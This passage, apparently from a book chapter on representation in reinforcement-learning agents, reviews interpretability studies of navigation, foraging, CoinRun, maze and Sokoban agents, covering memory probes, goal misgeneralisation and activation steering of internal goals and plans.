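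and for a failed one is zero. The average was 62.9%. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it gets past, and they told this program whether left or right was the better way round. It always arrived, but its efficiency was only 46%. An agent with a depth camera, from an earlier study with a larger training set, reached 83%.

Two experiments show that the agents depend on memory formed during the episode. When the researchers wiped an agent's memory at every step, it almost never reached the goal. When they let it keep only its most recent observations, its performance improved with the number of steps it could keep, up to about 1,000, in which it travels about 89 metres on average. Intervening on the memory in this way tests whether the agent uses it, but the method is crude because a truncated history can put the network in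 states that never occurred in training. The researchers therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory length. These did better than the truncated ones at the same length, but even with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers could feasibly train, they didn't match agents with unlimited memory.

The other experiment trained an agent in a single building with fixed coordinates. It learned the shortest routes and always succeeded there, but it failed every time in a new building. This agent presumably stores the building's layout in its weights, whereas the agents trained in many buildings have to learn a building's layout as they move through it and keep it in their activations.

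A linear probe of an agent's memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether its last move had ended in a collision. A probe that used only ten of the network's 3,072 state values reached 96%. The agent has no collision sensor, so it must have combined its last action with the change in position. Wijmans and colleagues call these values collision-detection neurons, but they didn't alter them to see whether the agent would behave as if it had hit a wall.

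### A second agent inherits the memory

Their main experiment resembles a study from the 1970s in which a person carried a chimpanzee around a field and showed it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee collected the food by shorter routes than the one it had been shown. Wijmans and colleagues let one blind agent, the explorer, find its way from start to goal. They copied its final internal state into a second blind agent, the successor, which began at the same start with the same goal. The explorer tended to follow walls and go down dead ends, while the successor took much more direct paths. The successor's efficiency was 85.0%, slightly higher than that of the best sighted agents.

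The increase from 62.9% to 85.0% overstates what the memory contributed, partly because the test leaves out the 5% of episodes in which the explorer never arrived. A fairer comparison is with successors that inherited either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that the experimenters had moved along the explorer's path. Both groups scored about 13 points lower in efficiency than successors with the trained explorer's memory, and the untrained network's memory was no more useful than an empty one. So the trained explorer had learned to store something useful about the building.

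The experimenters trained the successor to read the memory it inherited, so it is like a probe that moves around. Its success shows that the information is present in the memory and that a network of the same design can learn to act on it. It does not show that the explorer itself acts on that information. The memory-length experiments show that the explorer uses something from hundreds of steps ago. Information about walls is by far the most likely candidate, because there is little else for the explorer to remember.

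Several results bear on whether the memory holds a map or a route. Successors did equally well when they had to go from the goal back to the start, so the memory isn't just a list of turns to replay. They also passed through places the explorer hadn't visited. When the explorer's path had been inefficient, points on the successor's path were on average 32 cm from the explorer's path, and 55 cm on the way back. These distances are only one or two forward steps, and cutting the corners of a remembered route could explain much of the deviation.

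Most of the gain came from leaving out detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% contained at least one excursion, a loop that brought the explorer back to roughly where it had been. The excursions averaged 101 steps. Decoders that recovered the explorer's past positions from its memory were less accurate for positions on excursions. The explorer apparently keeps only what leads to the goal. That is efficient for its task, but a person who had mapped the building would also remember the dead ends.

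The researchers also trained a decoder to use the explorer's final memory to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true floor space as a percentage of the area that either covers. The average was 32.5% with a trained explorer's memory and 12.5% with an untrained network's. When an explorer had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall opposite, as in a corridor. The second wall may come from the many floor plans the decoder was trained on rather than from the explorer's memory. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder needs general knowledge of floor plans as well as the memory.

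Results for sighted agents were inconclusive. A trained agent's memory scored slightly worse than an untrained network's on the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better on a measure that gives equal weight to open floor and obstacles (61.8% against 53.1%). An agent with a depth camera can see the wall in front of it, so it has less need to remember it. Generalising from blind agents to robots with cameras is therefore risky.

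### The foraging agents

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies the question in a much less restricted task. Its agents move around ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares in which they have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. They see only the 9 by 11 squares around them. Food comes in patches that run out and slowly refill, and every episode takes place in a new arena. The agents are *model-free*, meaning their designers gave them no component for predicting the effects of their actions. Each has a recurrent network with 512 units.

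Trained agents explore in loops that start and end near the centre, then switch to travelling fairly directly between patches they have found. Agents without recurrence got stuck circling small areas and died much sooner. To find out what guided the choice of patch, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions by five agents. The strongest predictors were how recently the agent had visited a patch and how many cows (their food) it had seen there. Agents were also slightly less likely to return to patches where they had met predators. The statistical model did not account for distance. A patch that an agent has just left is usually nearby, so some of the preference for recent patches may be a preference for near ones.

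The researchers then trained linear decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions from the network's current state. The decoders predicted positions relative to the centre of the arena better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. A single decoder worked across many arenas. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the predictions of future positions as a sign of planning.

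That interpretation goes further than the evidence. The chance baseline is calculated from how far the agent moves on average, so a state that held only the agent's current position and direction of travel could beat it if the agent tends to keep going the same way. Wijmans and colleagues also tried to decode future positions from the blind agents, and the decoders did better than chance 10 steps ahead but not over long horizons. The decoders were wrong when the agent was about to double back, which it would have avoided if it had known what was coming.

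As with the grid agent, training encouraged the position code. The researchers had added an objective that required the network to report its position relative to the start. When they trained agents without it, position decoding fell to chance. Those agents did worse in large arenas, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the agents' movements looked much the same. So either the decodable position code doesn't produce most of the looping and returning, or agents trained without the objective store position in a format that a linear decoder can't read.

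Comparing agents trained with and without an objective, or with and without recurrence, shows what training needs to produce a good forager. It doesn't show which internal states a trained agent uses, and the researchers didn't edit those states to find out. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, accept that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from its alternatives. An agent walking towards food may have planned its route, be deciding at each step from memory, or be following a simple rule. They think the decoded future positions make planning the more likely explanation.

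An intervention could help test whether an agent steers by its decoded position. Experimenters could wait until the agent sets off for a patch that is out of view, then shift the decoded position 10 squares to the east. If the agent steers by that position, it should end up about 10 squares west of the patch, too far away to see the patch and correct its course. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* reports interventions on the plans of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, so tests of this kind are feasible. The foraging paper makes weaker claims about maps than about planning, and states in an appendix that its agents "do not yet use structured maps".

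### Maps and the five questions

| Question | Grid agent (2018) | Blind agent (2023) | Foraging agent (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carried** | Yes: its own position and the goal's | Yes: collisions, past positions, nearby floor space | Yes: past and future positions |
| **Usable** | Yes: the policy network receives the code directly | Yes: a network of the same design learned to act on the memory | Probably: a linear decoder succeeds |
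| **Used** | Yes: changing the goal code redirects the agent | Yes for old memories in general, but not shown for any particular content | Not tested |
| **Able to misrepresent** | Yes: it searches where a false code puts the goal | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Decoupled** | Yes: the goal is hidden | Yes: it avoids walls that it cannot sense | Probably: it returns to patches out of view |

Whether the grid agent can misrepresent its goal depends on the function the goal code acquired in training. Training kept the policy network's response to this code because that response brought the agent back to a rewarded place. A code for an empty spot is wrong by that standard, and the agent acts on the error. A similar test for the blind agents would be to give a successor the memory of a different building. If the successor then detoured around walls that exist only in the other building, its memory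 would be misrepresenting the building it was in. If it only became less efficient, the memory might just be interfering with its navigation.

The case for a map is strongest when an agent uses memory to move towards or around things it can't currently sense. The measure $R$ counts this kind of information. The blind agents provide the clearest example. With its position sensor also switched off, a successor trained for this condition could often complete trips of up to about 5 metres using only the inherited memory and its own last action.

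Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as shortcuts. They note that a stricter definition, from the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel in 1978, requires an animal to reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is starting from. Nobody has shown that the blind agents can do this. They always receive their coordinates except in the tests without a sensor, and their successors travelled only between the two ends of the explorer's route. The evidence supports a memory of where the way is clear between two places, which works in both directions and leaves out most of the wrong turnings. This is more than a list of turns but less than a floor plan.

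## Game agents: value estimates and mistaken targets

To choose where to go, an agent needs to know more than which way is clear. People often describe game-playing agents as choosing whatever they estimate to be best, or as having a goal such as a coin or a piece of cheese. The first description implies that the agent represents how good an outcome would be, and the second implies that it represents a target.

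### Estimates of future reward

A value function estimates the *value* of a state $s$, its expected long-run reward under a policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent must run past saws, enemies and pits of lava to reach a coin, which is the only reward. Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.999, and an agent has a 90% chance of reaching the coin in 100 steps and otherwise dies. The value of its state is then $0.9\times0.999^{100}$, or about 0.81.

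A network's estimate of this number can be wrong by a measurable amount. If the network outputs 0.81 but the agent dies in half of its runs from that state, the estimate should have been about 0.45. The number also concerns future events that depend partly on the agent's own behaviour, so the same scene has a lower value for a clumsier agent.

### The swirling leaf

Radical enactivists deny that ordinary skilled action needs representations. In *Radicalizing enactivism*, Hutto and Myin (2013) argue that basic minds interact with their surroundings without content, and that only minds shaped by a culture have content. Roberts, in his review *Radicalizing Enactivism*, summarises the view as exempting only the most linguistically sophisticated processes from its denial of content. Hutto and Myin later gave the example of someone chasing and grasping a leaf swirling in the wind. The person's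 movements are directed at the leaf, but on their view the person doesn't represent it.

Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) reply in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that the enactivists have the wrong kind of representation in mind. The enactivists take as their model the "fly detector", the cell in a frog's eye that responds to a small, dark, moving dot. Reinforcement learning instead uses states that stand for the expected outcomes of actions. A future reward can't trigger a present state the way a fly triggers a fly detector. Reward also depends on the agent, not only the object, since sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey but not for a cat. Rusanen and colleagues therefore think that value estimates could be representations even if fly detectors aren't.

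The contrast with detectors is less sharp than this suggests. A network that plays CoinRun can compute its value estimate from a single image, in which case the pixels set it off much as the dot sets off the frog's cell. A barometer's needle likewise responds only to the present air pressure, although people use it to forecast tomorrow's weather. What connects the estimate to the future is its training, which reduces the squared difference between the estimate and a target based on the rewards that followed,

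$$\left(\hat V(o_t)-\hat V_t\right)^2,$$

where $\hat V(o_t)$ is the network's estimate for the observation $o_t$ and $\hat V_t$ is the target. Rusanen and colleagues emphasise that reward, not accuracy, is the measure of success in reinforcement learning. That is true of the agent as a whole, but this part of its training penalises inaccuracy directly, which gives value estimates a clearer standard of correctness than most internal states have.

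Hutto and Myin could reply that a value estimate has no content, even though it covaries with later reward and training gave it a function. According to a review of their later book *Evolving Enactivism*, they accept that some states of organisms have the biological function of targeting objects, but deny that these states represent the objects. Shea thinks that a suitable function and an exploitable correlation are enough for content, so the disagreement is about what content is. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2021), a companion to the article by Rusanen and colleagues, claims only that reinforcement learning "can be given a representational interpretation". Egan, who treats content as a gloss, could also accept that claim. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether the estimate affects what the agent does.

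### When the estimate selects the action

The agents that Rusanen and colleagues describe have a *forward model*, a component that predicts which state each action will lead to. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value in the next state:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s_t,a)\,V(s').$$

Suppose a robot can reach for the leaf now or wait. Reaching has a 70% chance of leading to a state worth 0.9 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth 0.1, so its expected value is 0.66. Waiting leads to a state worth 0.5, so the robot reaches.

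A *Q-learning* agent doesn't use a forward model. It learns a separate estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action, which is the reward to expect from taking that action now and the best-rated actions afterwards. Once trained, it picks the action with the highest estimate. With estimates of 0.66 for reaching and 0.5 for waiting, it also reaches. If an experimenter lowers the first number to 0.4, it waits. The estimate passes the test for use because changing it changes the action as we would expect from its supposed content. The estimate can also be false, and one that is too high for reaching can make the agent reach when it should have waited.

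However, the choice depends only on which number is larger. Adding 5 to both estimates, or doubling them, wouldn't change any action. So the trained agent uses the information that reaching is better than waiting, but not the information about how much reward to expect. The amounts matter during training, because the algorithm moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state:

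$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment.

Many game agents, including the CoinRun agents that researchers have examined most closely, learn with an *actor-critic* algorithm instead. The *actor* is the policy, which turns an observation into a probability for each action. The *critic* estimates the value of the current state. After each action, training compares the outcome with what the critic had estimated. In the simplest version, this difference, called the *advantage*, is

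$$\hat A_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(o_{t+1})-\hat V(o_t).$$

If the critic's estimate is 0.80 before a jump and 0.88 after it, and the jump brings no immediate reward, the advantage is about 0.08. Training then makes the actor more likely to jump in scenes like that one. If the estimate falls, training makes the jump less likely.

After training, the actor computes its action probabilities from the observation alone, so engineers can delete the critic's output without changing any action. The value estimate helps to explain why the agent acquired its habits, but not how the trained agent produces a particular action. Rusanen and colleagues' reply therefore works for agents that compare estimates when they act, but for an actor-critic agent it shows at most that training used representations of value.

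However, the actor and critic often share most of their layers, and deleting the critic's output leaves those layers in place. These layers may still contain information about value, and the actor may use it.

### What actors and critics encode

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by giving the actor and the critic separate networks. They use the example of an assembly line inspector to show why the two might need different information. The inspector is an agent that sees the parts on the line and must accept or reject the next one. It gets a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

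To act perfectly, the actor needs only one bit, whether the next part is good. The critic needs the number of parts left, because each one is a chance to earn more. If the next part is good on both lines, an ideal actor treats a line with two parts left the same as a line with ten, but their values are very different. Conversely, two lines with three parts left have the same value under perfect play, even if the next part is good on one and defective on the other. An actor that received only the ideal critic's internal state couldn't distinguish these two lines, and its best policy would be to reject everything.

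Garcin and colleagues then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and measured the mutual information between internal states and several features. The table shows how the mutual information changed when the actor and critic had separate networks instead of sharing one.

| Feature | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
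| The reward that followed | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states came from successive steps | −96% | +324% |

Most of these results fit the assembly line, with the actor's states specialising in actions and the critic's in how the level will develop. The second row is surprising because the actor's states carried more information about later reward after the separation, even though nothing trained the actor to predict reward.

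Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor might have learned from the critic how to extract value information, or the critic might have influenced which situations the agent got into during training, so that its observations contained more value information. To decide between these explanations, they divided the value information in the actor's states by the value information in its observations. This ratio didn't change significantly, which supports the second explanation.

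So even if a probe could read value from such an actor, that would be poor evidence that the agent acts on estimates of value. Garcin and colleagues measured information but didn't alter the actor's states, so their results don't show whether the actor uses any of it.

### Features in a CoinRun network

In 2020, interpretability researchers published a study of a network they had trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. Its actor and critic shared their layers. The network had no memory and computed both a value estimate and action probabilities from a single 64-by-64-pixel image.

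The researchers wanted to know which internal states affected the value estimate. They took the activations $a$ of one middle layer, imagined scaling them up from zero to their actual strength, and added up how sensitive the value estimate was to each activation along the way:

$$\left(\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha\right)\odot a,$$

where $F$ computes the value estimate from the layer's activations and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The results add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with the layer at zero. After combining activations that contributed in similar ways, the researchers found features for coins, for saws, for enemies moving left, and for anything moving right. Coins usually raised the estimate and saws usually lowered it.

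They then edited the network's weights so that the next layer could no longer read a chosen feature. This is a form of ablation. They tested each version on 10,000 levels:

| Share of levels lost to | Original | Saw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saws | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemies moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemies moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |

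The edits made the agent partly blind to the chosen object and changed little else. The researchers had found the features through their effect on the value estimate, but removing them changed the agent's actions, so the actor must have been using them too. When the researchers made the saws invisible in the image, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, more than the edited agent did, so the network had other ways of detecting saws.

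The network also made mistakes that look like misperceptions. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step, as it would for a coin. Another time, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network responded to the crouching agent as if it were a saw. These errors were too brief to affect what the agent did, so they don't count as misrepresentation in the full sense.

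Labels such as "coin" are less certain than the edits suggest. The coin feature also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the image, where the game displays the agent's speed. Because a coin and a long wall appeared together at the end of every level, the researchers couldn't cleanly separate their effects. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with almost no difference in training.

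### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version of CoinRun in which the coin was always beside a wall at the far right. To separate the coin from the end of the level, they then tested the agents with the coin at random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues something other than what the designers rewarded.

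The success rate alone would not have revealed the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit a coin by accident. In a later experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treats it as invisible, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

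Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the number of misses. Rohin Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

Similar experiments separated other features that had appeared together in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so its choice depended more on colour than on shape. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. They were trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying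 to reach a corner of the screen where the game displayed pictures of the keys it already had. This is a plausible case of misrepresentation, since the agent moved as it would if the pictures were keys lying in the maze.

### Wrong about the coin or right about the far right

We could say that the CoinRun agent misrepresented the coin as being at the far right. We could also say that it correctly represented the far right and went there. In training, these descriptions fit equally well, and Langosco and colleagues give a formula from which we can see why. For a path $\tau$ and two candidate goals $R_1$ and $R_2$, it implies that

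$$\frac{p(R_1\mid\tau)}{p(R_2\mid\tau)}=\frac{p(\tau\mid R_1)}{p(\tau\mid R_2)}\times\frac{p(R_1)}{p(R_2)}.$$

The first fraction on the right compares how well the two goals predict the path. When the coin is always at the end, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same paths, so the fraction is 1 and no amount of training data can support one goal over the other. When the coin is moved, the agent's path supports "reach the end", but "go to the wall" and "keep moving right" still predict the same paths.

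Langosco and colleagues therefore replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. Agents reached it 114 times and walked through it every time. The researchers also gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The coin made no detectable difference to the value estimate, which was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, yet the actor kept going, as if its goal were to move right. This confirms that a goal we infer from the critic may not describe the agent's behaviour.

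Walking through the end wall is good evidence that the agent learned to "keep moving right", but it isn't conclusive. In training, touching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never experienced standing at the wall with nothing left to collect. An agent heading for the wall, or for a coin it represented as being there, might therefore not have learned to stop.

The formula also applies only to behaviour. An instrumentalist might be satisfied with the goal that best predicts the agent's path, but a realist would ask what its internal states are about, and its training history gives only part of the answer. Training rewarded running right because the coin was on the right, so by Shea's standard an agent that misses the coin fails at what training shaped it to do. That failure doesn't imply that any of its internal states is false, just as a heart can fail to pump blood without misrepresenting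 anything.

To find out whether the agent was wrong about the coin, experimenters would have to look for a state that normally follows the coin's position, put the coin in the middle of a level, and then change the state. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | State with the coin in the middle | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misrepresents the coin's position | A state that follows the coin in other scenes wrongly marks the far right | Correcting it sends the agent to the coin |
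| The agent represents the end of the level | A state marks the end, wherever the coin is | Marking a different place as the end sends the agent there |
| The agent represents the coin correctly but doesn't use this | A state correctly marks the middle | The agent still runs right |
| The agent only has a habit of moving right | No state for a target is needed | Changing a decodable position doesn't redirect the agent |

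The first explanation requires the state to sometimes follow the coin independently of the wall. Otherwise, we would have no more reason to call the state a mistake about the coin than a correct response to the wall. The yellow-brown shape in the 2020 study is a better candidate for a mistake about a coin, because the feature involved usually responded to coins.

### The cheese in the maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran internal tests of this kind on a different agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner instead.

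Mini and colleagues first looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach it. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps the agent would have to take. The agent seems more likely to go for cheese that is close in a straight line, even if the route there is long.

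The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. They identified by eye 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used them, they copied the activity of these channels from one maze into another, across 200 mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly through the cheese's position, but they must also carry other information that affects its moves.

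They could also redirect the agent by hand. In the most striking experiment, they set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they used the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$ of the $n$ moves on the direct route to the chosen square,

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

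Averaged over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a score of 0.647, the agent would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

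An active spot in these channels could mean either "the cheese is here" or "go here". The two are hard to tell apart because the agent's only use for the cheese is to go to it. One result favours the first reading. When the copied activity marked a place far from the top right, the agent tended to ignore it, as it often ignores real cheese there. We would expect an instruction to go somewhere to work at any distance from the corner. An active spot seems more likely to represent where the cheese is, and later layers weigh that against the agent's tendency to go to the corner.

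If that is right, we have a possible answer for the maze agent that we lack for the CoinRun agent. In Mini and colleagues' examples, the channels mark the cheese correctly even in parts of the maze where it never appeared during training. So when the agent heads for the corner, the correct position probably had too little influence on its choice. The edits also show that the state can misrepresent where the cheese is, because editing in a false cheese position sent the agent to the wrong place.

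Mini and colleagues also tried steering the agent with a "cheese vector", which they computed by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. But adding the vector didn't make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. A similar vector for the top right corner had the opposite pattern, in that adding it drew the agent to the corner but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. So neither vector simply sets how strongly the agent pursues a goal.

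### Changing goals with probe directions

The maze network's target is easy to find and edit because the cheese has a location and the network's channels are laid out like the maze. Researchers later tried to change the goals of an agent whose possible goals aren't places. Their agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and earns rewards for a long series of achievements, such as gathering wood, making tools and fighting monsters. It is a transformer with about 5 million weights that takes a sequence of past observations as input.

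The researchers trained linear probes on the agent's internal states to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. For example, an observation that shows wood in the player's inventory and a crafting table beside it is enough to predict that the player will probably craft something. When the researchers used the probes' directions as steering vectors, the agent didn't switch to other goals.

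They concluded that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals in its activations, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. The probes found no information about goals beyond what was in the raw observation, but a state can represent something that is also visible in the input, as the cheese channels do. The failed steering shows only that these particular directions don't control the agent's choice of goal.

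Their second approach was to change the weights. They trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, for example one given only for killing cows or making torches. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough to make the original agent do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. The sets of weights for similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, overlapped considerably. When the researchers transplanted the weights for two tasks at once, the agent usually pursued both.

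The researchers interpret the transplants as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, and they found no sign of a general mechanism that could be redirected to a new goal. Each change of goal required its own retraining, whereas in the maze network, editing a single activation could make any of many squares the target.

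## The Sokoban agent that forms plans

The Craftax researchers found reflexes that further training had strengthened one goal at a time. Reflexes help less in Sokoban, where one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and has to push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, if nothing is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level can no longer be solved unless that corner is a target.

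Other mistakes take longer to show. For example, a corridor might have a target at its entrance and another box and target at its far end, with a box standing next to the entrance. Pushing that box straight onto the near target plugs the corridor, so the player can never reach the far box, even though the push looks like progress. The player should first push the near box out of the way because of the box at the other end of the corridor.

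### A network with time to think

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC, a family of agents that play Sokoban very well. A DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. In the most studied version, each of three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. The values of one of these numbers across the whole board form a *channel*. To update a square, a layer mostly uses the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, so detailed information spreads about one square per update. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a *tick*.

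Training was model-free, and nobody gave the network a procedure for searching through moves. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that they gave their DRC 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step.

It nevertheless behaves as if it looked ahead. DRC agents match or beat MuZero, which does have a predictive component and a search procedure, and they can solve levels with more boxes than they were trained on. They also do better with extra time. When experimenters showed a DRC the first picture ten times before letting it act, its success rate rose by 4.7%. In 2024, Taufeeque and other researchers found that a DRC often pauses on its own for a few steps before acting. But extra computation could help a network do many things besides planning.

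### Reading off a plan

*Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, a 2025 paper by Thomas Bush and colleagues, looked for the plan inside a DRC. They started with two features of each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** will the agent step onto this square later in the episode, and if so, from which side will it come next time?
- **Box push direction:** will the agent push a box off this square later, and if so, which way will the next one go?

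Each feature has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. An experimenter can fill in the correct values only after the episode ends, because they depend on what the agent does later.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for a square. The agent never revisits most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. They therefore scored each value separately with

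$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, say, and $R$ is the share of true "left" squares that it finds. They then averaged the five scores, so that each direction counts as much as "never". For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board. These are the averages for the network's second layer:

| Feature | Network, one square | Picture, one square | Network, 3-by-3 patch | Picture, 3-by-3 patch |
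|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

A wider view improves the picture probes a lot but barely improves the network probes. This is evidently because the network stores what it has computed about a square at that square's position in its memory.

The baseline in this comparison is easy to beat, though, because a linear formula that sees nine squares can't trace a route across a board. The scores show that the network has computed something that predicts its later behaviour, but this could also be true of a network with no plan, if its behaviour were regular enough.

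### How the plan grows

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers call the whole set of arrows the agent's internal plan.

The plan takes several ticks to form. Arrows appear beside boxes and lengthen forwards, while others appear beside targets and lengthen backwards, often for several boxes at once. Some routes then change. In one level, the arrows first led a box down through a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next ticks, they shifted to a longer route. In another level, arrows from two boxes led to the same target. The upper box could reach only that target, and the lower box's arrows then moved to a different one. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the arrows went around it. When they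 removed a wall, opening a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in some levels but not in others.

The researchers built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show what can happen but not how often. They also ran 1,000 episodes in which they made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks. The arrows predicted its later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks.

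They also built corridor levels like the one described earlier, 80 for each corridor length. The agent solved at least half of the levels without any extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long. It needed two steps of standing still to do the same when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. We would expect this if a chain of arrows has to grow backwards from the far box to the entrance before the agent makes its first push. But we would also expect it if something simpler travelled down the corridor, such as a signal that there is more to do at the other end. The researchers had to change the arrows to find out whether the arrows themselves matter.

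### Writing in a different plan

Bush and colleagues did this by steering. To write a "left" arrow onto a square, they added the "left" probe's 32 learned weights to the network's 32 numbers for that square.

They tried this in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and in 200 where it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short way. The experimenters wrote "never" onto the squares of the short way at every step. They also wrote an arrow onto the start of the long way until the agent (or the box) had set off. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long way. As a control, they used random lists of weights, scaled to a similar size.

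| Layer | Walking route, probe's weights | Walking route, random weights | Box route, probe's weights | Box route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one list to the next. Perhaps disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The probe's weights still did much better in every row, and the difference was clearest for box routes in the third layer. When the researchers left out the "never" marks, the interventions worked less well, especially for walking routes.

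Even so, an arrow at the start of the long way may act as little more than an instruction for the next step. Another experiment tested whether an arrow for a later step could change an earlier one. It used 200 corridor levels that the agent couldn't solve without extra time. The experimenters wrote a single arrow onto the target at the corridor's entrance, marking it as a square that the agent would later step onto on its way in. The arrow didn't concern the box beside the entrance, but when they wrote it into the second layer, the agent usually pushed that box out of the way first and solved the level, as it does when given extra time.

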